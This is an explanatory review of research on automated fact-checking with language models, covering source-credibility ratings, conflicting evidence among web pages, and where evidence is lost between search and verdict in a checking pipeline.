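Bad sources do less harm if the model reading them recognises them as unreliable. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports an August 2026 experiment in which NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

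On average, chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than search engines, although NPR had to define failure differently for each. A chatbot failed if it repeated the falsehood or did not challenge it, and a search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page gave only false information. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, while those from Microsoft's Bing missed most of them.

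Chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates, so the chatbots' advantage seems to have come more from how they used the pages than from avoiding propaganda sites. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. A judge that considered sources in this way would be much harder to mislead than one that only compares wording.

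Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The rarity of the questions matters less for a checker, which regularly handles rare claims. But NewsGuard had already found and documented all the falsehoods tested, so the test is weak evidence about obscure claims that no government has promoted.

Full Fact (2026) tested whether publishing a correction helps by asking chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after it published its own articles on them. Several models gave misinformation both times. Before publication, there may have been no reliable page for a model to find. Afterwards there was one, so a lack of reliable pages cannot fully explain the later errors. The search tool may not yet have indexed the article, or the model may have found it but relied on other pages.

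### CONFACT: does knowing the source help?

A checker could also use information about publishers. Ge, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), using CONFACT, a set of claims for which Google returned pages on both sides. To build it, they started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had found true or false, 566 from AVeriTeC and 2,614 from a similar collection, FactCheckQA. They used GPT-4 to turn each claim into a yes-or-no question, then searched Google for each question in September 2024 and saved the top ten pages.

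GPT-4 then labelled the pages as supporting or refuting the claim. It found at least one page of each kind for 611 claims, which is 19.2% of the total, although the paper prints 17.8%. Human annotators reviewed these claims, and 287 of them (9.0% of the total) entered the set of claims with conflicts that people recognised, so GPT-4 found conflicts about twice as often as people did.

The annotators also rated the publishers and considered about 96% of the mainstream news sources neutral or better. Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged 30% of the sources in this comparison as unreliable, and the annotators trusted 69.8% of those.

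Ge and colleagues tried using credibility at three points:

- **Before ranking.** The checker removes pages from publishers with low ratings.
- **During ranking.** The checker adds credibility to relevance, so that a passage's score is relevance + β × credibility. They set β to 0.8. In one version, credibility is a number between 0 and 1. In another, it is 0 for any publisher below 0.3 and 1 for the rest.
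- **During judging.** The judge reads a description of each publisher next to the passage, including its record of accuracy and any bias.

Suppose the travel site has a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2. The formula gives it a score of 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.06. The council minutes, with a relevance of 0.5 and a credibility of 0.9, score 1.22 and rank above it. But a university page about bandstands in general, with 0.4 and 0.95, scores 1.16 and also ranks above the travel site, although it does not mention Pellow. If pages like this fill the top five places, the judge receives no information about the claim.

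The table shows results on the 611 claims for three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Each cell gives accuracy and then macro-F1, both out of 100. Macro-F1 weights performance on true and false claims equally. The credibility ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No information about publishers* | | | |
| Answer directly | 71.4 / 66.1 | 78.4 / 46.0 | 77.6 / 70.8 |
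| Take a majority vote of the passages | 79.9 / 46.0 | 79.7 / 45.9 | 79.5 / 45.8 |
| Ignore misleading passages | 72.2 / 63.3 | 78.9 / 69.5 | 76.1 / 70.7 |
| Reason first | 77.6 / 68.5 | 72.3 / 67.7 | 75.5 / 71.5 |
| *Credibility before or during ranking* | | | |
| Remove low-rated publishers | 71.5 / 66.3 | 78.4 / 69.9 | 77.7 / 71.0 |
| Weight by credibility, 0 to 1 | 67.8 / 62.8 | 75.6 / 65.6 | 75.1 / 67.8 |
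| Weight by credibility, 0 or 1 | 68.1 / 63.6 | 74.3 / 64.6 | 74.5 / 67.7 |
| *Judge sees the publisher's background* | | | |
| Answer directly | 73.2 / 68.0 | 79.2 / 70.5 | 79.9 / 73.1 |
| Reason first | 78.1 / 68.3 | 71.9 / 67.8 | 76.9 / 73.9 |
| Ignore misleading passages | 74.5 / 64.6 | 80.0 / 70.1 | 73.7 / 69.0 |
| Judge each passage, then combine | 76.8 / 68.4 | 67.9 / 64.4 | 66.6 / 64.5 |

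(Qwen's 46.0 for answering directly is almost certainly a misprint, since no mix of right and wrong answers to 611 questions gives that figure together with an accuracy of 78.4.)

Accuracy alone is misleading here because 486 of the 611 claims were false, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. Majority voting did little more than answer "no" every time, since its scores work out to only 2 of the 125 true claims recognised for each of the three models.

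Showing the judge the publisher's background helped most, but the gains were small. It raised Mistral's macro-F1 by 2.2 points when the model answered directly and by 2.4 when it reasoned first. Llama gained 1.8 points when it answered directly and lost 0.2 when it reasoned first. The paper's text mentions a 10-point gain for Llama, but its results show at most 3.2 points on these claims when the method of answering stays the same.

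Weighting the ranking by credibility lowered the macro-F1 of Llama and Mistral by 2.5 to 3.4 points. As in the bandstand example, the most credible publisher may not have the most useful page. Removing low-rated publishers changed the two models' scores by less than 0.2 points.

Ge and colleagues also had a language model research the publishers that Media Bias/Fact Check had not rated. Filtering with these added ratings lowered macro-F1 by 3.8 points for Llama and 2.2 for Mistral. In a separate test, the automatic ratings matched expert ratings only 70% of the time. In one case, a mistaken rating led the judge to rely on a campaigning website over Full Fact on whether Britain's deficit had fallen.

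All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. Ge and colleagues found no clear advantage from using GPT-4o instead, but the NPR test suggests that newer chatbots can question a source without being given its rating. Nobody has yet shown how much information about a publisher's background would help these newer chatbots.

### The case against credibility lists

Lists of rated publishers often omit the sites for which a checker most needs a rating. The list that Vykopal and colleagues used covers about 8,000 sites, and only about 30% of the pages in Elsweiler and colleagues' study had a NewsGuard rating. Neither the travel site nor the local-history page about Pellow's partner is likely to be on such a list. A checker that rejects unrated sites therefore loses the evidence for a true claim, while one that accepts them also accepts the false claim. Better ratings of large newspapers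 would not help in either case.

Lists also depend on the judgement of the people who compile them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings carries over to their method, and Vykopal and colleagues warn that such ratings may reflect regional or cultural assumptions. A checker that uses these ratings may mark down claims that appear mostly in outlets the raters dislike or know little about, so disagreement over a publisher can look like a factual error by the chatbot.

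Publishers can also get around a list by posting elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped citing Pravda websites in March 2025 but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Vykopal and colleagues' scheme classes social media as mixed, so the same story could get a better rating if it were posted there.

Finally, an outlet's rating doesn't show whether a particular page is correct. In 2026, Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right and resisted entrenched falsehoods, but that some used old figures. Several chatbots gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers in Britain as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. A page from before the increase could support the wrong answer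 even if it came from an excellent publisher.

Rating each page would address this, and SourceBench begins to do so by scoring pages for freshness, accuracy and named authors. But such signals can mislead too. On one set of factual questions, Jin and colleagues found that systems citing pages with more accountable authors tended to give fewer correct answers. The comparison covered only nine systems, so the pattern may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to treat a named author as a sign that a page is right.

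## Claims on which the sources disagree

Even reputable pages can disagree. Their authors may have reached different answers or answered slightly different questions. In CONFACT, by contrast, the claims have known answers and the conflicts come largely from poor sources.

Good sources disagree more often about some claims than others. Song and colleagues rarely found mixed evidence in their sample, but *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a quarter of unambiguous questions turn up contradictory evidence.

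### Why reputable sources disagree

The table gives five reasons, with a claim for each. The claim about snakes comes from a question in Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, and the others from questions in Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), *DRAGged into Conflicts*. *Conflicting* is a fourth verdict, for claims with good evidence on both sides.

| Reason | Claim | What the sources contain | Verdict it deserves |
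|---|---|---|---|
| Experts have not settled the matter | Fasting benefits people with diabetes. | A few small studies report weight loss and a lower need for insulin. Other pages advise people with diabetes not to fast. | Conflicting |
| The answer changed | 258 people have visited the International Space Station. | 244 by September 2021, 258 by May 2022 and 279 by March 2024 | Supported in a text about May 2022, contradicted in one about March 2024 |
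| The claim has two readings | Coral snakes live in Africa. | Old World coral snakes do. New World coral snakes live in the Americas. | Supported for the Old World group, contradicted for the New World group |
| The sources define a quantity differently | King Fahd International Airport is the biggest in the world. | It covers the most land, but Atlanta's airport handles the most passengers. | Supported by area, contradicted by passengers |
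| The claim mixes fact with value | Unlimited holiday is good for employees. | Arguments for and against | A verdict on each measurable effect, and none on whether the effects are good overall |

Only the claim about fasting needs the verdict *conflicting*. For the claims about the space station, the snakes and the airport, every source could be right, and a more precise claim would get an ordinary verdict. The checker may be able to find the missing detail in the original text. If a chatbot's answer about African wildlife mentions coral snakes, the term almost certainly refers to the Old World group. If the text doesn't show which reading is meant, the checker could report a verdict for each reading.

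Sources can also support a narrower claim when they disagree on the broader question. Doctors disagree about whether to recommend fasting, but the claim "A few small studies found that fasting reduced the need for insulin" is supported.

Some disagreements disappear when the checker reads the full pages. Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events, such as the start of a company division and the release of a car. A checker that read only the snippets could easily have reported a conflict.

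### What happens when a checker has to pick a side

Liu and colleagues point out that checkers such as FActScore and SAFE treat everything they retrieve as a single source. They may therefore count a claim as supported if one document supports it, even when another contradicts it. Such a checker could accept one chatbot's claim that fasting benefits people with diabetes and also accept the opposite claim from another chatbot. VeriScore's rule would make both claims inconclusive. This is more consistent, but both chatbots would lose points as if they had made a mistake.

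A majority vote among web pages favours whichever side has published more. Suppose that 70% of the pages about a dispute take one side and that a search returns a random sample of them. A judge that reads one page will favour that side 70% of the time, and two independent checks of one page each will reach opposite verdicts 42% of the time. With a majority vote of five pages, the side with more pages wins 84% of the time, and with nine pages, 90%. Reading more pages makes the verdict more stable, but the verdict still depends only on how much each side has published. A side may publish more because it has better evidence or because it has something to sell.

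A judge that evaluates the pages instead of counting them can still rely on the wrong features. In 2024, Wan and colleagues gave five language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, controversial yes-or-no questions with two paragraphs from real web pages, one supporting each answer. They measured how often a model agreed with each paragraph before and after editing it. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or made a paragraph less persuasive. Adding a statement that the text was about the question made the paragraph considerably more persuasive, although its argument had not changed.

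The models had to answer yes or no using only the two paragraphs, so they could not report a dispute or use information from their training. All five models are now old. Who published a source does affect later models' answers, but other cues can outweigh it.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting statements about invented people, buildings and events, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Eleven of the 13 preferred statements from both governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media users. But repeating the statement from the less credible source could reverse the preference. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

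When Schuster and colleagues included "can't be answered" as an option, most of the models still usually selected one of the two conflicting statements. The three OLMo 2 models assigned "can't be answered" a probability of 1% or less when they were given no information about the sources, although both statements were equally plausible. One of the Qwen 2.5 models assigned it 59%.

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that models follow the date of evidence more consistently than explicit information about its reliability. This helps with figures that change over time, such as the number of visitors to the space station. It could mislead models in a scientific dispute, where a small recent study may be weaker evidence than a large older one.

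Telling a model to be balanced does not help much. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B write reports from documents that disagreed about subjects such as web design. With ordinary instructions, between 51% and 54% of the claims in the reports had documents both for and against them. Detailed instructions to hedge and mention conflicts changed this by at most 2 percentage points, and for Qwen they made it worse. The way claims were measured may partly explain this result. If a report says that one source recommends a technique and another advises against it, an extractor could split that into two one-sided claims.

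### Conflicting and missing evidence in AVeriTeC

AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims, has separate classes for claims with conflicting evidence and claims with too little evidence. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which seven teams' systems checked 1,000 claims from 2024 that fact-checkers had examined. A system earned credit for a verdict only if it had also retrieved more than half of the facts in the evidence that human annotators had used.

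| Correct verdict | Claims | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 222 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Refuted | 719 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Not enough evidence | 42 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | 17 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

No system scored above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or on claims with conflicting evidence, and four systems scored zero on both. The best scores correspond to about four of the 42 claims in the first class and one of the 17 in the second. Low scores for supported and refuted claims show that retrieval was a problem throughout, but retrieval does not explain why the systems did so much worse on the other two classes.

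Teams in the contest had little reason to work on these two verdicts, because getting all 59 claims right would add at most 5.9 percentage points to a system's overall score. Akhtar and colleagues note that some teams left the two verdicts out. Teams also had to use open models on a single graphics chip, with an average of one minute per claim, so a larger model with more time might do better.

A smaller human evaluation looked at the systems' verdicts separately from their retrieval. People read the evidence that the systems had retrieved for 198 samples and gave their own verdicts. Where they considered the evidence conflicting, the systems had answered *refuted* 65% of the time, *supported* 24% and *conflicting* only 6%. These percentages are based on very few samples, but they suggest that the systems gave one-sided verdicts even when they had retrieved mixed evidence.

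The class sizes do not show how common disagreement is. A claim entered the test set only if two annotators reached the same verdict from the same evidence. If they disagreed, another pair tried, and if that pair also disagreed, the organisers discarded the claim. This rule makes the labels more reliable, but it probably removes many of the most contestable claims. The share of conflicting claims also varied between test sets, at 6.3% in 2023, 4.1% in 2024 and 1.7% in 2025.

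The class also mixes different problems. One of its claims, made by the American politician Morgan Griffith in November 2020, was that the United States "has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years". According to the reference evidence, emissions fell 12%, from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017. Carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. These figures are consistent with one another, but the claim is ambiguous. It is true if it means emissions were lower than in 2007 and false if it means they fell every year.

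A checker can at least test whether its verdict of *conflicting* matches the evidence it has marked. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) required that verdict whenever the judge had marked passages both for and against the claim, and rejected it if either side had none. The program replaced any verdict that broke this rule with *not enough information*. On 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rule changed five verdicts, all of them wrong, and three became right. Only six of the 100 claims belonged to the conflicting class, too few to show much about how well the checker recognised real conflicts.

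### Detecting and classifying conflicts

The most direct way to detect a conflict is to judge each document separately. ConflictScore compares every claim with every document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim has conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

Liu and colleagues tested how well Gemini 3.5 Flash detects conflicts between sources, using 2,293 examples. It found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. Many of the examples came from altered documents, which may contain clearer contradictions than ordinary web pages. On examples from Wan and colleagues' controversial questions, it found 94% of the conflicts but also reported conflicts in 16% of the examples that had none.

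Checking each claim against each document separately would take 230 judgements for a response with 23 claims and ten documents, compared with 23 if the judge read all the documents together. But Liu and colleagues warn that reading them together is often less accurate, because models tend to merge or overlook contradictory details in long texts.

ConflictScore also measures how strongly the evidence opposes a claim. If D⁺ documents support the claim and D⁻ contradict it, the ratio is:

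D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

If four documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the ratio is 0.2. But if all five contradict the claim, the ratio is 1, the worst possible score, even though the documents agree with each other. A high average could therefore mean that a text is one-sided on contested matters or that it is wrong. The ratio also gives a conspiracy website the same weight as a medical journal.

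Showing a model that sources conflict can help it correct its answers. Liu and colleagues gave four models the conflicts in their own answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, and had them answer again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. But one model, which had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing it was also illegal.

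Why sources conflict also matters, because outdated pages and expert disagreements need different responses. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators classified each set of results and then discussed any differences, and a third reviewed the outcome.

| Type | Questions | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answers directly |
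| Complementary information | 115 | Combines the answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Presents the sides neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Uses the latest answer |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignores the false source |

The category "Complementary information" includes claims that can be read in two ways and quantities that can be defined differently. "Conflicting opinions or research" includes both unsettled science and differences in values. A checker would need to divide these categories further, since a difference in values may leave no factual question to settle. The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so the counts do not show how common each type of conflict is on the web.

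The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly identified the type of conflict for 65.3% of the questions. With ordinary instructions, a version that reasoned before answering handled conflicting opinions as intended only 36.2% of the time. Its mistakes included giving only one view or strongly favouring one. The figure rose to 73.3% when the model first had to identify the type of conflict, and to 87.9% when the researchers told it the correct type. But when the model identified the type itself, its score on questions without a conflict fell from 78.4% to 74.7%.

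Models have improved only a little at this task. In October 2026, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test on 406 of the questions (*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, 2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same questions. Giving Gemini 3.8 Flash more time to reason lowered its score to 66.7%.

Eleven decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, scored between 50.0% and 67.0%. They cost at most 41 cents per thousand questions, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For eight of the 11, sending Gemini the quarter of questions with the least certain answers gave results statistically indistinguishable from using Gemini for every question, at 25 to 37% of the cost.

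The models had difficulty distinguishing sources that disagreed from sources that could all be right. When Khatri and colleagues replaced the single question about the type of conflict with a series of yes-or-no questions, one decision model classified 89 of the 102 conflicts of opinion as complementary information. A checker that made this mistake might mark a disputed claim as supported.

### Choosing a winner with ArbGraph

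Other methods try to resolve the conflict. *ArbGraph* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this before a model writes an answer. It splits the retrieved documents into claims, removes claims with little connection to the question and merges claims that mean the same thing. It then links pairs of claims that support or contradict each other.

Each claim has a credibility p between 0 and 1. In each round, the program selects the three contradictions with the highest intensity:

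I = (p₁ + p₂) / (1 + |p₁ − p₂|)

The formula gives a higher intensity to pairs in which both claims are credible and their credibility scores are close. Two claims that each score 0.6 have an intensity of 1.2, while a pair scoring 0.9 and 0.5 has an intensity of 1.0. A language model reads the two claims and the claims that support them, then chooses between the two unless it finds too little evidence to decide.

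The program adds 0.8 to the winner's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and subtracts 0.8 from the loser's. If both claims started at 0.6, the winner would rise to 0.77 and the loser would fall to 0.40. A second loss would lower the losing claim to 0.23, below the cut-off of 0.3, and the program would withhold it from the model that writes the answer.

With the small model Qwen3-4B, ArbGraph's answers contained 83.3% of the facts in the reference answers of a benchmark called LongFact, compared with 79.2% for the best competing method and 63.5% for ordinary retrieval. On a second benchmark, 33.3% of the claims in ArbGraph's answers were unsupported or incorrect, compared with 51.4% for ordinary retrieval. Both parts of the design seem to matter, since the LongFact score fell to 66.1% without the links between claims and to 75.8% when the program had to choose a winner even with too little evidence.

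These tests measured written answers, not verdicts on claims, and the evidence came only from Wikipedia. In Niu and colleagues' main example, one page said that the United States had joined the East Asia Summit in 2011, and another said that President Trump had skipped its 2017 meeting. Ordinary retrieval led to the conclusion that the United States was not a member, whereas ArbGraph distinguished membership from attendance.

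That approach suits errors and misunderstandings, where one answer is right, better than a dispute over fasting, where it can drop the losing side before anyone reads the answer. The option not to choose a side offers some protection, but only if the model identifies the matter as unsettled. Otherwise ArbGraph may confidently state one side's view when experts disagree.

### Should contestable claims get a verdict at all?

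In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers treat political facts as unambiguous, although people can reasonably interpret many of them in different ways. Fact-checkers have to decide which statements to check, how to divide them into facts and what evidence to compare them with. Uscinski and Butler thought these decisions lacked the rigour of a scientific method, and they especially criticised verdicts on claims about causes and the future.

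The verdict on Griffith's claim about emissions depends largely on which years a fact-checker compares, even if every figure is correct. Comparing 2017 with 2007 favours Griffith, while comparing 2018 with 2017 favours the critics.

Michelle Amazeen, who studies political communication, replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had condemned fact-checking as a whole on the basis of selected examples, and that fact-checking organisations usually agreed when they examined the same claims. Such agreement is good evidence that their verdicts are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, since the organisations could share assumptions or rely on the same experts.

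Measured agreement among fact-checkers depends heavily on which claims they rate and how finely they rate them. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared PolitiFact's and Snopes's verdicts on 749 claims and found only one conflict after adjusting for minor differences in the ratings. Chloe Lim (2018) found that PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in between. The fact-checkers in Aslett and colleagues' study also agreed only moderately.

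These results support a compromise. Many claims have clear answers, such as when the *Titanic* sailed, and Uscinski and Butler's objection is no reason to withhold a verdict on those. For claims like Griffith's, a checker could show both comparisons and let readers decide which one matters.

Disputed claims are hard to score. Counting them as errors penalises a chatbot for discussing contested subjects, but leaving them out of the score lets it state one side of a dispute as fact without penalty. A fairer rule would give credit to a text that mentions the disagreement and mark down one that hides it. This would require the checker to read each claim together with the sentences around it, because the acknowledgement may be in a different sentence.

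## Evidence missing, not found, or found and misread

A verdict of *insufficient* does not show which step of a check failed. The claim about Arthur Pellow's apprenticeship gets that verdict because no page records the apprenticeship. The claim that he ran his practice with the surveyor Henry Moore could get the same verdict, even though a local-history page confirms the partnership.

| What went wrong | In the check on Pellow's partner | What could fix it |
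|---|---|---|
| The index lacks the page | The search tool never indexed the local-history site. | Another search tool |
| The search misses the page | Pages about the sculptor fill the results. | A better query |
| The checker drops the page | The page ranks ninth, and the judge reads eight. | Better ranking |
| The judge misreads the page | The page says that Moore "joined Pellow's office", and the judge expects the word "partner". | A better judge or clearer instructions |
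| A later rule overturns the verdict | The judge answers *supported* but does not mark the passage that shows it. | A better rule |

A developer who sees only the verdict could easily fix the wrong part of the system, for example by enlarging the search index when the judge misread a page, or by improving the judge when the search never returned the page.

### Following the evidence through a checker

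Researchers can locate the failure if they use claims for which people have already recorded the evidence. In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues followed this reference evidence through a checker and looked for it at each stage:

1. the collection of pages that the checker can search
2. the candidates, up to 40 passages that a search returns
3. the packet, up to eight passages that the judge reads
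4. the judge's verdict
5. the final verdict, after a program has applied some rules to the judge's reply

Annotators sometimes record several sets of evidence, each enough to settle the claim. The evidence at a stage is complete if it includes every passage from at least one set. For example, if sentence 3 settles a claim by itself and sentences 5 and 8 settle it together, a packet with sentence 3 is complete, but one with only sentence 5 is incomplete because it lacks sentence 8.

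The checker lost evidence at the first stage where the evidence is no longer complete. This does not prove that the loss caused a wrong verdict, because another page the annotators never recorded might have settled the claim.

### The same claims in small and full collections

Pavlíček and colleagues traced 293 claims. One hundred came from FEVER, a benchmark of claims about facts in Wikipedia, and 100 from AVeriTeC. The other 93 came from FEVER 2.0, which contains claims written to defeat checkers. The judge was Qwen 3.5, a model with 9 billion parameters. The basic checker ran one search per claim, matching both words and meaning, then ranked the results.

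They checked every claim against a small collection and a full one. The small collections contained only evidence that annotators had used: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and one to ten of the annotators' questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. The full collections contained 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and, for AVeriTeC, 55 million passages from archived web pages.

Almost any search of the small collections finds the evidence, so most of the remaining errors must arise after the search. One search put complete evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The checker still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and in 56 of those cases the judge had complete evidence in view.

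| Errors on claims with reference evidence | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection but not among the candidates | 0 | 28 |
| Among the candidates but not in the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure, such as a reply in the wrong format | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence in the packet, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

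With the full collections, accuracy on all claims fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. Labeling every AVeriTeC claim false would have given an accuracy of 66%.

The drop from 56 errors to 20 in the last category does not mean the judge read better. Complete evidence reached it for only 115 claims, nearly all from Wikipedia, and it misjudged 20 of them (17%). In the small collections, it had misjudged 23 of 127 Wikipedia claims with complete evidence (18%).

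All 37 errors with absent evidence were on AVeriTeC claims. Of the 99 claims whose annotators had cited a web page, only 39 had every cited page in their collection, and the search returned all the cited pages for only six. Absent pages do not explain the whole loss of correct verdicts, because even on the 39 claims with every page present, correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13. On the other 60, they fell from 38 to 23, a smaller proportional loss. The evidence had also changed form, from answers that annotators had written with a verdict in mind to the raw text of web pages.

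On the Wikipedia claims, the checker made 27 errors on claims with evidence in both collections. Its accuracy fell with the full collections because of the 65 claims whose correct verdict was *insufficient*. It got 49 of these right with the small collections and 14 with the full ones. The small collections had nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims, which made *insufficient* an easy answer. All of Wikipedia included related pages, and the judge usually gave a firm verdict based on them. Nobody examined whether those pages justified the verdicts, so some of the apparent errors may result from gaps in the benchmark's labels.

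The samples are small, and the researchers had used all 293 claims while developing the checker. A larger model might read and search better. For AVeriTeC, the two columns of the table also measure different things, because in the full collections any passage from a cited page counted as finding that page, even if the useful sentence was elsewhere on it. But the fall in accuracy is too large to attribute to chance, and the basic checker scored about the same on 714 Wikipedia claims that the researchers had not used before (63% on FEVER and 52% on FEVER 2.0).

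### Correct verdicts that the rules overturned

In the small collections, 34 claims that the benchmark labels true or false received the verdict *insufficient*, although the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself returned *insufficient* for 15 of those 33, and the program's rules assigned it to the other 18.

The rules were meant to stop the checker from giving verdicts it could not justify. One required the judge to have marked at least one passage as pointing the same way as its verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Another required a *supported* verdict to include a statement that the evidence covered the whole claim. A third dealt with conflicting evidence. The last applied to claims with words such as "said" or "announced", and had the model check whether the passages showed who said what and when.

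A rule can hide a judge's error, as it did with the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours exactly those contributions. The judge reasoned that the claim was wrong and marked the sentence as contradicting it, but entered *supported* as its verdict. Because there was no supporting passage, the program changed the verdict to *insufficient*.

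The same mistake happened with five of the 33 claims. A program that took the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages would have got all five right. Larger models made the mistake too. When ten models judged identical packets, eight gave a total of 27 verdicts that each contradicted all of the model's own confident marks. In 19 of these cases, the marks pointed to the correct answer.

The rules changed 24 of the 293 verdicts. They made ten correct verdicts wrong, corrected five, and replaced nine wrong verdicts with other wrong ones. The rule about reported speech overturned seven of the ten correct verdicts, including one on the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", where the program mistook "states" for a verb of speaking. Without any rules, the checker would have got 71 of the 100 AVeriTeC claims right instead of 65.

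The 15 claims on which the judge itself chose *insufficient* suggest that it required more explicit evidence than the annotators did. For example, a source calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film was not enough for the judge to reject the claim that it was a horror film, and a story's appearance on a satirical website was not enough for it to label the story false. Another claim gave a percentage that the judge would have had to check by dividing one published count by another. These explanations are tentative because the language model Claude proposed them and no person independently validated them.

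Replacing the judge with a larger model might not have helped. In the test of ten models, each model marked between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims with firm labels as *insufficient*, and the 9-billion-parameter model marked the fewest. But nobody traced the evidence in those packets, so some of the models may have been right to choose *insufficient*.

### Why longer searches recovered little

With the full collections, a single search did not retrieve complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims, which left evidence for a longer search to find. Pavlíček and colleagues tried three kinds of longer search. In the first, the model judged after each search whether the evidence was enough and, if not, identified what was missing. The second split the claim into questions and searched for each. The third used an agent that chose its own searches and decided which passages to read.

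| Method | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 1.0–1.1 | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| One search, run again | not reported | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Ask what is missing | 2.3–2.7 | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Split into questions | 4.6 | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Agent | 7.7–10.9 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

Rerunning the basic checker changed its scores by two to five points, even though the judge received identical text for 292 of the 293 claims. Most differences between methods are no larger than this.

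The extra searches rarely found what the first had missed. Asking what was missing, or splitting the claim into questions, completed the evidence for at most three more claims in each benchmark. Splitting the claim changed the evidence packet for about four in five claims, but the new packets led to 16 new mistakes as well as 18 corrected verdicts. Each packet still held only eight passages, so a new passage could push out a useful one.

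The agent found complete evidence for 107 claims but passed it to the judge for only 89, whereas a single search delivered it for 115. In 71 cases, the agent stopped because it had started repeating itself. On the 714 new Wikipedia claims, it scored 54.2%, against 55.7% for a single search. Its six-point lead on AVeriTeC could be real, but the researchers did not repeat that test on new claims.

The one modest success was asking what was missing, which corrected seven verdicts and made one wrong when a single running copy of the model handled all the calls, reducing random variation. This raised accuracy by one to four points per benchmark, far less than the accuracy lost by moving to the full collections.

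### Answers based on snippets alone

A checker can also find the right page and never open it. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the tested models were trained, such as athletes' clubs, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna and six set-ups of open models the same ten search results for each fact. The ten always included a page with the current answer, so errors could not come from the index or the query.

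Access to these results raised accuracy on claim checks by 27 to 42 percentage points. The models still gave outdated answers, and did so more often when they hadn't opened any pages.

| What the model did | Outdated answers |
|---|---|
| Read only the snippets | 6.4% (87 of 1,366) |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% (17 of 990) |
| Cited a page that it had opened | 1.3% (8 of 632) |

When Luna used its own search tool, it opened no pages in 54% of cases. In one test, dated August 2026, it had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, got 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim, citing PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March.

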